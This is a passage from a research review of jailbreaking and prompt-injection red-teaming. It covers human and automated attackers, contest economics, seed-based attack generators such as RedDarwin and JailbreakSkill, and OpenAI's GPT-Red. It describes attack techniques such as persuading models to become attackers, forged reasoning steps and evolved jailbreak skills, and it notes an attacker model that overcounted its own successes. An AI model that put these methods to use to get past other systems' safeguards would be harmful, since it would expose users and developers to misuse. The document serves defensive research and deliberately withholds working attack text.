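Panfilov and colleagues predict that people will fall behind for a different reason, namely that target models will become more capable than people. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using the four automated methods and the unlocked attacker models described earlier. They measured each pair's success as the share of 50 harmful requests that the attacker got answered within 25 tries, using whichever method worked best.

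They measured general capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice exam. Better attackers succeeded more, and success fell sharply once the target's score passed the attacker's. To describe this, they first converted each score p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The capability gap is then

gap = log-odds of the attacker's score − log-odds of the target's score

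and the predicted success rate follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(k × gap + b))

Here k sets how steeply success changes with the capability gap, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. The typical values across targets were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, which give a 31% success rate in the equal case. A model with stronger safety training has a curve further to the right, so an attacker needs a bigger capability advantage to reach the same success rate.

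For their forecast, Panfilov and colleagues gave a human attacker a fixed score of 89.8%. Their formula then gives these success rates as targets improve:

| Target's exam score | Predicted human success |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

No people took part in the study, and the human score of 89.8% is an assumption. Few hobbyists would score that high on an exam that covers many academic subjects, and jailbreaking may not depend on most of them. The forecast is also fragile near the top of the scale. It uses log-odds, so moving from 95% to 99% widens the gap about as much as moving from 80% to 95%, and a few faulty exam questions could change the prediction a lot.

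Panfilov and colleagues also note that people keep learning and can apply a trick that worked on one request to the next. A curve for attackers of fixed ability does not account for this.

### What happened with newer models

Recent human results only partly fit the forecast. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, often within hours. These results don't refute the curve, because it covers 25 tries with set methods, while an expert can spend a whole day revising one idea. Success per attempt could fall steeply even if determined experts still get through. In the institute's biology tests, the time experts needed rose from ten minutes to over seven hours, which may reflect such a decline.

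It is much less clear that capability caused the decline. In the indirect injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues compared the attack success rate against each model with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. The correlation was −0.31, which is in the predicted direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.3). With only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so a strong relationship could easily have gone undetected.

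Much besides capability affects how easily a model can be broken. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on science, but contestants broke Gemini in 8.5% of chats and Kimi in 4.8%. The more capable Claude models were harder to break, which fits the curve, but Anthropic may also have trained them differently. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more than capability. The contest also tested prompt injection, which may follow a different pattern from jailbreaking.

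Four early Llama models in Panfilov and colleagues' own data are a similar exception. They resisted attackers far more capable than themselves, probably because of unusually heavy safety training. People could therefore fall behind sooner than the curve predicts if developers invest more in safeguards, or later if they invest less.

Trained attackers are harder for the theory to explain, because their skill can grow while their general capability hardly changes. Nasr and colleagues' attacker model at first got uniformly low scores against the Data Sentinel defence. Midway through training, it found a few partly successful prompts and quickly refined them into an attack suited to that defence. It probably did not become much better at academic exams during that training. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve may not capture such a jump, but add that attackers trained on one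 target often do poorly on newer ones.

### An attacker without human tactics

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that doesn't use a list of human tactics. The researchers, at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, give an attacker model a harmful request, or just a written policy describing a category of harm, and ask for 1,000 to 10,000 different prompts at once. A small open model, Llama 3 8B, answers each prompt five times, and a judge checks whether the answers are harmful. The researchers then try the prompts that drew a harmful answer all five times on the real target.

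On HarmBench, this basic version got GPT-4o to answer 99.5% of requests and Claude 3.5 to answer 96.0%. In the same comparison, PAIR, which revises its prompts one after another, got 39% and 3%, and the persuasion attack got 42% and 2%. The large number of prompts explains some of the difference, but Hu and colleagues say that generating prompts in parallel also works better for the same amount of computing.

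Against Circuit Breakers, Jailbreak-Zero succeeded on 83% of requests. That is well above the rate Scale AI's testers achieved, but nobody has compared the two on the same requests with the same judge. The results show that a simple program can outperform people on models from 2024, but they don't show how it would do against a current model behind good classifiers.

"Without human tactics" also needs qualification. The researchers supplied no tactics, but the attacker model had learned from text that may well include published jailbreaks and discussions of them, so it could be recombining human ideas.

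In a further version, the researchers train the attacker model on its own results, using successful prompts as good examples and failed prompts as bad ones. They report that the attacker stays effective after safety training teaches the target to resist an earlier round of its attacks. If so, it avoids one weakness of trained attackers, at least when it can keep attacking the same target.

Hu and colleagues also measure how varied the prompts are and how closely they resemble real users' messages. They find that both goals conflict with a high success rate, because an attacker can succeed more often by repeating a few strong ideas or by writing prompts that no real user would send.

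### What a human break costs

Success rates alone can't show which kind of attack is the better buy. A developer who wants to find weaknesses also needs to know the price of each new one:

cost per distinct break = (labour + prizes + platform + queries) / number of distinct breaks

Labour costs cover the attackers' time and the work of designing tasks and judging results. Platform costs cover building and running the website, and query costs cover the computing that the target models use. A break is distinct if it adds something that earlier breaks did not, and the organiser has to define what counts as an addition.

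The injection contest offered $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 breaks, or about $4.63 per break. This figure counts only prize money and treats every break as distinct. It slightly overstates the prize money per break, because the prizes also covered a pilot round whose breaks are not in the total.

Models that are harder to break cost more per break. Dividing the prize money equally among the 271,588 chats gives about 15 cents per chat. Contestants used about 12,000 chats on Claude Opus 4.5 and broke it about 60 times, which comes to roughly $30 per break, compared with about $1.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These costs are only estimates, because the organisers did not pay by the chat.

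The cost depends far more on how "distinct" is defined. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario but kept near-copies, so the 63 breaks from the simulation template together account for about $290 of the prize money.

| What counts as distinct | Number | Prize money per distinct break |
|---|---|---|
| Every break | 8,648 | $4.63 |
| Up to nine breaks for each model in each scenario | 2,679 | about $15 |
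| One break for each model in each scenario | about 380 | about $105 |
| One break for each tactic on the organisers' list | 27 | about $1,480 |

A developer who wants training examples might reasonably use the figure from either of the first two rows. Even the last row's figure would be too low for someone looking for new kinds of attack, since contestants already knew many of the tactics.

Unpaid labour is the largest cost left out. The 50 most active contestants averaged nearly 230 chats a day, or about one every two minutes over an eight-hour day. If every chat took two minutes, the contest used about 9,000 hours of labour, and the prizes came to less than $4.50 an hour. At $20 an hour, labour would add about $21 to the cost of the average break and $133 to the cost of each break of Opus 4.5, for totals of about $26 and $163. The two minutes and the $20 are both guesses, but labour would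 still cost more than the prizes if its true cost were a quarter of this estimate.

Contestants also get fun, practice and a chance of a job, so the organiser may never have to pay this amount, but a company that hired the same people for private testing would. The $4.63 also excludes the cost of the staff who built the 41 scenarios, the models that served as targets and judges, and the researchers who analysed the results.

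The 2025 agent challenge paid $171,800 for 62,137 breaks across 968 combinations of model and scenario, which is $2.76 per break or about $177 per combination. Nasr and colleagues' contest cost $500 in prizes per challenge. These figures can't be used to rank the organisers, because the models and tasks differed and a prize pool stays the same however many people enter.

### What an automated break costs

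Nasr and colleagues report the search program's effort in queries, not dollars. The median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. These medians exclude scenarios where the program failed, just as the Crucible solving times exclude people who gave up.

The last column below includes the failed runs. It counts all 800 queries for each one, which is probably too many, and treats the median as an average.

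| Target | Scenarios broken | Median queries to first success | Rough queries per broken scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 100% | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 75% | 58 | 330 |
| GPT-5 Mini with MELON | 71% | 110 | 440 |
| GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard | 49% | 82 | 910 |

Each query costs more than a single chat message because it includes a full run of the agent, a call to the model that scores the attempt, and a share of a call to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length before writing eight new versions.

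The program stops once it has broken a scenario, so the fairest human figure to compare it with is the $105 for one break per model and scenario. If the program needs 910 queries per success, it is cheaper when a query costs less than about 11 cents, and if it needs 13, it is cheaper at up to about $8 a query. Automation is therefore probably cheaper wherever it works, even before counting any human labour. To match the $4.63 per human break, the program would need queries to cost about half a cent each in the hardest case, but most of those human breaks repeated a success on the same model and scenario.

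Automated methods vary greatly in cost. GCG, an older attack that computes a seemingly meaningless string, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries per string. Jailbreak-Zero needs 5,000 to 50,000 answers per request, but they come from a small model that the attacker can run privately. The attacker then sends very few prompts to the real target, which saves money and makes the provider less likely to notice the attack and close the account.

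Hu and colleagues also count distinct jailbreaks more strictly than most contests do. A successful prompt is unique only if its wording has little overlap with any earlier success. They consider a category of harm covered if 10,000 generated prompts yield more than 1,000 unique successes, or fewer than ten prompts per unique success. They measure the number of different topics separately.

The automated figures also leave out labour. Nasr and colleagues wrote scoring rules for particular defences, gave their trained attacker the relevant part of each defence's paper, and checked the successes by hand. A developer who reuses the program on fifty systems can spread that work across all of them, whereas each new contest needs new prizes.

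Cost per break is also of little use for comparing scenarios that the program never broke. There were about nine of these among the shared scenarios, and spending more on the program might not have helped, while the crowd had already broken them all. A developer could run the program first and offer prizes only for the scenarios it fails to break. That should cost less than asking people to break all 29, though it would also give them less practice on easy targets, which may be how some of them learn.

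The cost of successfully attacking the strongest models is unknown. FAR.AI's unsuccessful search gives only a rough lower limit of $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's experts used inside information to break GPT-5.6, but nobody has published the cost of their time.

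## How human attacks seed automated attack generators

Most programs that attack language models start from seeds, which are human-written attacks or tactics that the program uses to generate new ones. People may supply the full text of an attack, only the idea behind it, or just a list of subjects and styles to try.

### From a transcript to a seed

Researchers first collect attacks from forums, contests, chat logs or published papers, and remove duplicates. They then separate each tactic from its wording, and combine tactics or vary the original attacks. They test the results on a target model, keep the ones that work, and often use these as seeds for another round.

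Suppose one player of the password game asks the Gatekeeper what the secret word is for, another asks how many letters it has, and a third asks the first question in French. A filter that removes exact duplicates would keep all three messages. A person would more likely see two ideas: asking about the secret's properties instead of the secret itself, and switching languages. A program that has these ideas can apply them to other secrets or combine them with other techniques, while a program that has only the messages can do little more than reword questions about the same secret.

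Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants*, do part of this sorting with arithmetic on text embeddings:

semantic drift = embedding of the finished attack − embedding of the plain request

If a request about fraud and a request about drugs use the same disguise, the two attacks differ a lot in meaning but should have similar drift. Grouping attacks by drift therefore sorts them roughly by tactic instead of topic.

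Deciding how strictly to remove duplicates takes judgement. One contestant's simulation template produced 63 breaks in the indirect injection contest, so a program that picked seeds at random from all successful attacks would pick that template 63 times as often as an attack that worked once. Keeping a single copy fixes this, but it discards the information in the other 62 about where small changes helped.

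### Three designs from 2023 and 2024

GPTFuzzer (2023) starts from complete jailbreak templates that people wrote, with a gap for the forbidden request. It is named after fuzzing, an old way of testing software by feeding it many variations of an input. GPTFuzzer mutates the templates, tests the new versions and keeps those that succeed. In tests by Wang and colleagues on seven models, including Llama 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPTFuzzer succeeded on an average of 66% of requests, compared with 38% for PAIR. Their efficiency figures imply that it used about 220 queries per request.

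WildTeaming (2024) mines tactics, rather than templates, from real users' chats with language models. Those users were pursuing their own aims, so they may have tried things that no contest organiser would think to ask for. WildTeaming then combines several mined tactics into a new attack.

The human contribution to Rainbow Teaming (2024) is mainly a grid in which each cell pairs a kind of risk with a style of attack. The program looks for the best prompt for each cell, often by altering a prompt from another cell. Empty cells show where the search has failed, but the program doesn't look for harms that people left off the grid. The persona experiments described earlier used a descendant of this program. The persuasive paraphraser of 2024 similarly worked through a list of techniques that people had drawn up.

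All three systems are now outdated as measures of model security, but current generators still use their designs. These generators differ mostly in how much they can change the material people supply.

### One conversation that turns models into attackers

Models with safety training usually refuse to help attack other models. Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, got around this with little human work. One experienced red-teamer at Scale AI persuaded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in conversation, to help with jailbreaking, and added general guidance on how to do it. The researchers then gave the same unedited conversation to 12 other models or versions, and ten of them became attackers too. The exceptions were an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which kept returning to refusals, and DeepSeek-R1, which responded as if the user wanted harmful content from it directly.

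Several experienced red-teamers among the authors also wrote eight strategies for the attacker to try. In each cycle, the attacker plans, talks to the target over several turns, gets a verdict from a judge and reflects on what went wrong. It can still see its failures during the next cycle. At first, people gave the feedback between cycles, but the researchers later replaced this feedback with fixed prompts and report that these worked just as well. They also stopped letting the attacker judge its own attempts, because it counted too many as successes. A second judge, whose verdicts the attacker never saw, checked the final results.

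Claude 3.7 Sonnet jailbroke GPT-4o on 97.5% of 200 HarmBench requests, about as often as expert human red-teamers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a harder target. The best attacker against it, OpenAI's o3, succeeded 60.5% of the time, still less often than the best older method.

The human strategies appeared to help most against the harder target, but the test favoured them. The attacker first had up to ten cycles to try its own approaches. It tried the human strategies only on requests where those had failed, with up to ten more cycles for each of the eight strategies. Kritz and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond ten cycles, which suggests that extra cycles alone would not have produced the whole gain. But the attacker also began each strategy with a clean history, and eight fresh starts with its own approaches might have helped as well.

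### Libraries that revise their own attacks

Newer systems keep a library of attacks and update it as they go. Wang and colleagues' JailExpert stores each past attack with its plain request, its template, how the request was altered, and a count of successes and failures. The researchers filled the library by running four published methods, including GPTFuzzer, on a separate set of requests. For a new request, JailExpert tries a typical attack from each group of stored attacks, starting with the one that seems to fit best, and updates the counts after every attempt.

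On the seven older models, JailExpert succeeded on an average of 90% of requests, compared with 73% for the best rival, AutoDAN-Turbo. It used only about 4.5 queries per request, as calculated from the published rates. That figure probably excludes the many queries used to fill the library, so it covers only the queries needed for each additional attack once the library exists.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakSkill*, start with 16 "skills" distilled from papers, code collections and web pages. A skill is a short document that explains when a tactic applies and how to carry it out, sometimes with a script attached. The 16 include role-play, encodings and fictional settings. To decide which to try next, the system ranks them with a formula that balances past success against lack of testing:

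priority = average score + 0.45 × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of attempts recorded for that category of harm, and n is the number that used this skill. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and N is 100. A skill that has averaged 0.5 over 40 attempts gets a priority of about 0.65, while one that has averaged 0.3 over four attempts gets about 0.78. The system tries the second skill first, despite its lower average, because it has been used less often.

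When the skills fail on some requests, a language model looks for a common reason for the failures, then revises a skill, combines several or writes a new one. This second stage raised the average success rate by 17.5 percentage points on AdvBench, an older public set of harmful requests, and by 13.4 points on HarmBench. On AdvBench, the gain against GPT-5.4 was 48.6 points.

Some of that gain may be luck, though, because the extra attempts could only raise the rate. The system also keeps any new skill that succeeds on even one previously failed request. A useless skill with a 2% chance of success on each of 50 such requests would pass this test 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). But Wen and colleagues report that several of the evolved skills worked on unseen requests and models, which is better evidence that those skills are real improvements.

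In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) go further and store whole attack procedures as programs. They converted 47 published jailbreak methods, in ten categories, into a common format. Kimi K3, working as a coding agent, then rewrote the programs, tested them on four models and read the complete records of the tests. It produced 47 revisions of single methods, 15 combinations of two methods and ten new attacks. The system kept 65 of these 72, and each of the 65 beat the older attacks it was compared with.

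The original methods had an average success rate of 18.8% on the four models. Revision improved 44 of the 47 methods and raised the average to 47.3%. One old method, which replaced words with emoji, had fallen to 0.5%. A revised version that kept the idea but fitted the code to each request reached 60.5%. Revision could also change how an attack searches for a good prompt, so some of the improvement may come from more tries per request.

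RedDarwin doesn't choose parents for its combinations by their own success. It looks at how well their offspring do, and draws each parent's usefulness at random from the distribution

Beta(1 + ΣR, 1 + Σ(1 − R))

where R is the success rate of one offspring. If four offspring have rates that add up to 3, the parent's expected usefulness is 4/6, or 67%. A parent with no offspring yet has an expected value of 50% but could draw anything from 0 to 100%, so it still gets chances. A human attack that rarely works can therefore stay useful if it contains a part that strengthens others. An organiser who keeps only successful attacks would throw such seeds away.

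### Do generators still need people's ideas?

Ma and colleagues chose the attacks of each kind that succeeded most often during development, then tried them on 50 new requests. The averages below come from their published results. The first column uses the development requests, and the other two use the new ones.

| Kind of attack | Old requests, same four models | New requests, same four models | New requests, three unseen models |
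|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods (5) | 50.2% | 39.2% | 37.5% |
| Revisions (5) | 85.1% | 78.9% | 66.1% |
| Combinations (3) | 97.7% | 95.2% | 71.6% |
| New attacks (3) | 97.2% | 85.0% | 55.1% |

The new attacks performed very well in development, but their success rates fell the most on unseen models. On one of these, Gemini 3.8 Flash, they averaged 23%, half the rate of the five published methods. It seems that the agent found weaknesses specific to the four models used in development, while attacks that stayed closer to human work held up better on other models. This evidence is tentative because there were only three new attacks, and a larger sample could easily change the result.

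Even the new attacks weren't free of human seeds, because the agent could see the existing library when it wrote them. A clean test of the seeds' effect would give the same agent the full library, half of it or none, with the same number of attempts each time. Neither RedDarwin's comparison nor the one by Kritz and colleagues does this. Jailbreak-Zero comes closer because it gets no list of tactics, but experimenters can't easily remove what its model learned about jailbreaking during training.

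In late 2024, OpenAI wrote that automated red-teamers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work. But it later trained an attacker for its Atlas browser that, OpenAI reports, can discover new and realistic prompt injections end to end. In July 2026 it announced GPT-Red, an attacker trained by self-play. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), GPT-Red earns rewards for successful attacks, while defender models earn them for resisting and still finishing their tasks, so each side's improvement forces the other to improve. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

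GPT-Red is the best current candidate for a system that invents tactics unaided, at least for prompt injection. gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*, a reposted news item, calls one of GPT-Red's attacks novel. The attack plants a forged step in the target's reasoning. But people in the indirect injection contest, whose results came out some months earlier, had already used fake reasoning steps thousands of times. GPT-Red may have found the idea independently, and its version may be better, but novelty is as hard to establish for automated attacks as for human ones.

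The same repost says OpenAI concedes that multi-turn and image-based attacks still need people. If so, the work left for people matches what skilled jailbreakers describe doing, which depends heavily on reading a long conversation.

The strongest systems probably need fewer human examples than they did in 2023 but still gain from them on unfamiliar targets. How much they gain is unknown.

### The commercial loop at Gray Swan

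Gray Swan also uses contest data in its commercial products. It sells Shade, an automated attacker, and Cygnal, a filter that monitors a customer's models and blocks dangerous inputs and outputs. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) reports that the Arena has produced more than a million high-quality attack records, which the company uses to train the models behind both products. Elsewhere, Gray Swan reports over three million attempts in total and says that most of its attacks are unpublished.

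In rough outline, contestants attack new models for prizes, Shade learns from their strategies and applies them to customers' systems, and Cygnal learns to block them. The loop then repeats, with new models and defences giving the next contest harder targets. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan also offers its findings to developers for safety training and designing safeguards.

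According to Forbes, human data sets Gray Swan apart from its competitors, and investors valued the company at $200 million in 2026. That is a reason to believe the data is useful, but it's weak evidence of how much the data improves Shade, because Gray Swan's descriptions don't compare a version trained on Arena attacks with one trained without them.

Developers also use Gray Swan's attacks both to improve their models and to test them. A model that has learned to resist tactics common in the Arena will probably do well on a test built from them, and its score may overstate its resistance to attackers from outside it. Gray Swan reduces this problem by running new contests and keeping some attacks private, but outsiders can't check how much the training and test attacks overlap.

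### Human attacks in safety training

To use an attack in safety training, a developer typically pairs it with the answer the model should have given. The developer also needs harmless requests that look similar, because if role-play appears only in attacks, the model may learn to refuse all role-play, including a request to rehearse a job interview.

An automated attacker can turn a modest set of human attacks into a very large training set and can keep attacking as the model improves. OpenAI uses its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in training its production models. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier on OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injection test. The Decoder reports that about 3.8% of some stronger injections still succeed. Because GPT-Red is meant to find its own attacks, these results can't show what human seed attacks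 contribute to training.

Training on known attacks may mostly teach a model to recognise their wording, as Scale AI's 2024 experiment suggested. RedDarwin's revisions also support this. Most of the published methods had become weak, perhaps partly because developers had trained against them, yet small changes made 44 of the 47 at least partly effective again. To block the tactic as well as the wording, a developer would have to train on many variations of each seed, which a generator is well suited to produce.

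### What generators inherit from their seeds

Seeds become less effective as developers patch models. Wang and colleagues give this as a main reason why systems with fixed templates need more and more queries, and it is why JailExpert keeps updating its success counts. Updating helps only while some attacks in the library still work. If they all fail, the counts are no help in choosing what to try instead.

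Gaps in coverage are harder to notice because a generator can still have a high success rate despite them. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 never asked the model to play a malevolent character, so a generator that only combined their tactics would have started without one of the most productive ideas of the following years.

Most skill libraries also store only ways of asking, and take the forbidden requests from public collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench. A slur that exists only in Filipino won't turn up, however well the program disguises the requests it has. For this kind of harm, people who know the culture may be more useful for supplying requests than for supplying tactics.

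Selection can narrow the range further, because a program that keeps only what succeeds will drift towards the few ideas that beat its practice targets. Ma and colleagues found that one of their revised attacks was much weaker than several others during development but had the highest success rate on Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 84%. They would have lost this attack if they had kept only the one that did best in development. Rainbow Teaming's grid protects against this by reserving a place for every combination of risk and style.

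High scores on old benchmarks may also partly reflect memorization. An attacker model's training data may include the benchmark's requests, published attacks on them and discussions of which attacks worked. Wang and colleagues built their library from requests that weren't in the test, and Ma and colleagues tested on requests that their agent hadn't practised on, but neither step controls for what was in the underlying models' training data. The target's safety training may have included the same material, which would make the attacker look weaker than it is, so the scores could be too high or too low.

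Agents that could choose freely from RedDarwin's library succeeded on all 50 test requests against GPT-5.6 Sol, using at most ten queries per request. FAR.AI failed to break the same model, but it was seeking reliable help with serious attacks, whereas Ma and colleagues used a public set of general harmful requests and a language model as the judge. They compared a sample of the judge's decisions with human ones and found strong agreement. The result is good evidence that old ideas can still get forbidden answers from a new model, but it does little to show that those answers would help anyone do serious damage.

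### Consent and credit

Under the terms in use in mid-2025, Gray Swan's contestants give the company and its partners an irrevocable, worldwide licence to use and share every entry for any purpose. Someone who enters to win a prize has therefore also agreed to help train a commercial product, though probably few contestants read the clause that way. Saying this plainly beside the entry button would make their consent more meaningful.

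Gray Swan (2025) reports that by June 2025 it had paid red-teamers over $370,000 and hired more than ten contractors from the Arena. But prizes reward the first or the most breaks, so a contestant whose single odd idea later improves Shade gets nothing extra. RedDarwin records which attacks produce strong offspring, which suggests that a company could trace such contributions and pay for them. The payment rules would need some care, because contestants might submit many small variations to claim as many descendants as possible.

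Some of what Shade learns from people may have come from another language model. The Arena's general rules required people to write their entries by hand, but for its weekly challenges, Gray Swan let them use AI tools to compose attacks as long as they sent each message themselves.

People whose chats are mined are in a weaker position than contestants. They may have agreed to share their conversations for research without expecting a program to extract their tricks for reuse. Removing their names protects their privacy but also makes it impossible to credit them.

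People who invent attacks lose credit most easily when a program separates the tactic from its wording. Copyright generally protects an attack's wording but not the idea behind it. The programs in RedDarwin's library come from published methods, so their inventors at least get a citation. JailbreakSkill also drew on web pages and deliberately dropped the original prompts, so hobbyists who posted a trick on a forum are unlikely to be credited. Kritz and colleagues set a better example by listing Scale AI's red team as co-authors.

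### Whether to publish attacks

Published attacks have been very useful to researchers. For instance, Scale AI's conversations made the later single-prompt and translation experiments possible. According to HackAPrompt's *Hack AI. Win Money*, the contest's organisers have released every submission from one of its tracks.

RedDarwin weakens the usual defence of publishing attacks, which is that developers patch an attack soon after it appears, so an old one does little harm. If an agent can revive most of a library of faded methods, a published attack keeps some of its value to an attacker long after the original text stops working. The 30-day wait that Gray Swan required for its weekly challenges gives developers time to fix the exact attack but probably not the weakness behind it.

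Keeping attack data secret also has drawbacks. A company with the largest private collection can sell protection against attacks that nobody else can study, which leaves smaller developers who don't buy it exposed. Hobbyists and criminals will keep trading methods whatever researchers decide, so withholding data doesn't keep an easily found tactic secret for long.

How much of an attack to publish depends on what the attack can obtain. Attacks that extract a made-up password or make an agent delete a pretend calendar are reasonable to publish in full because they teach researchers about tactics and obtain nothing of value, though some would need little change to work on a real system. For a method that reliably gets biological weapons advice from a current model, it seems better to describe the tactic publicly in general terms and give the text to the affected developers. Kritz and colleagues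 similarly described their method openly but printed only excerpts of the conversation that makes it work.
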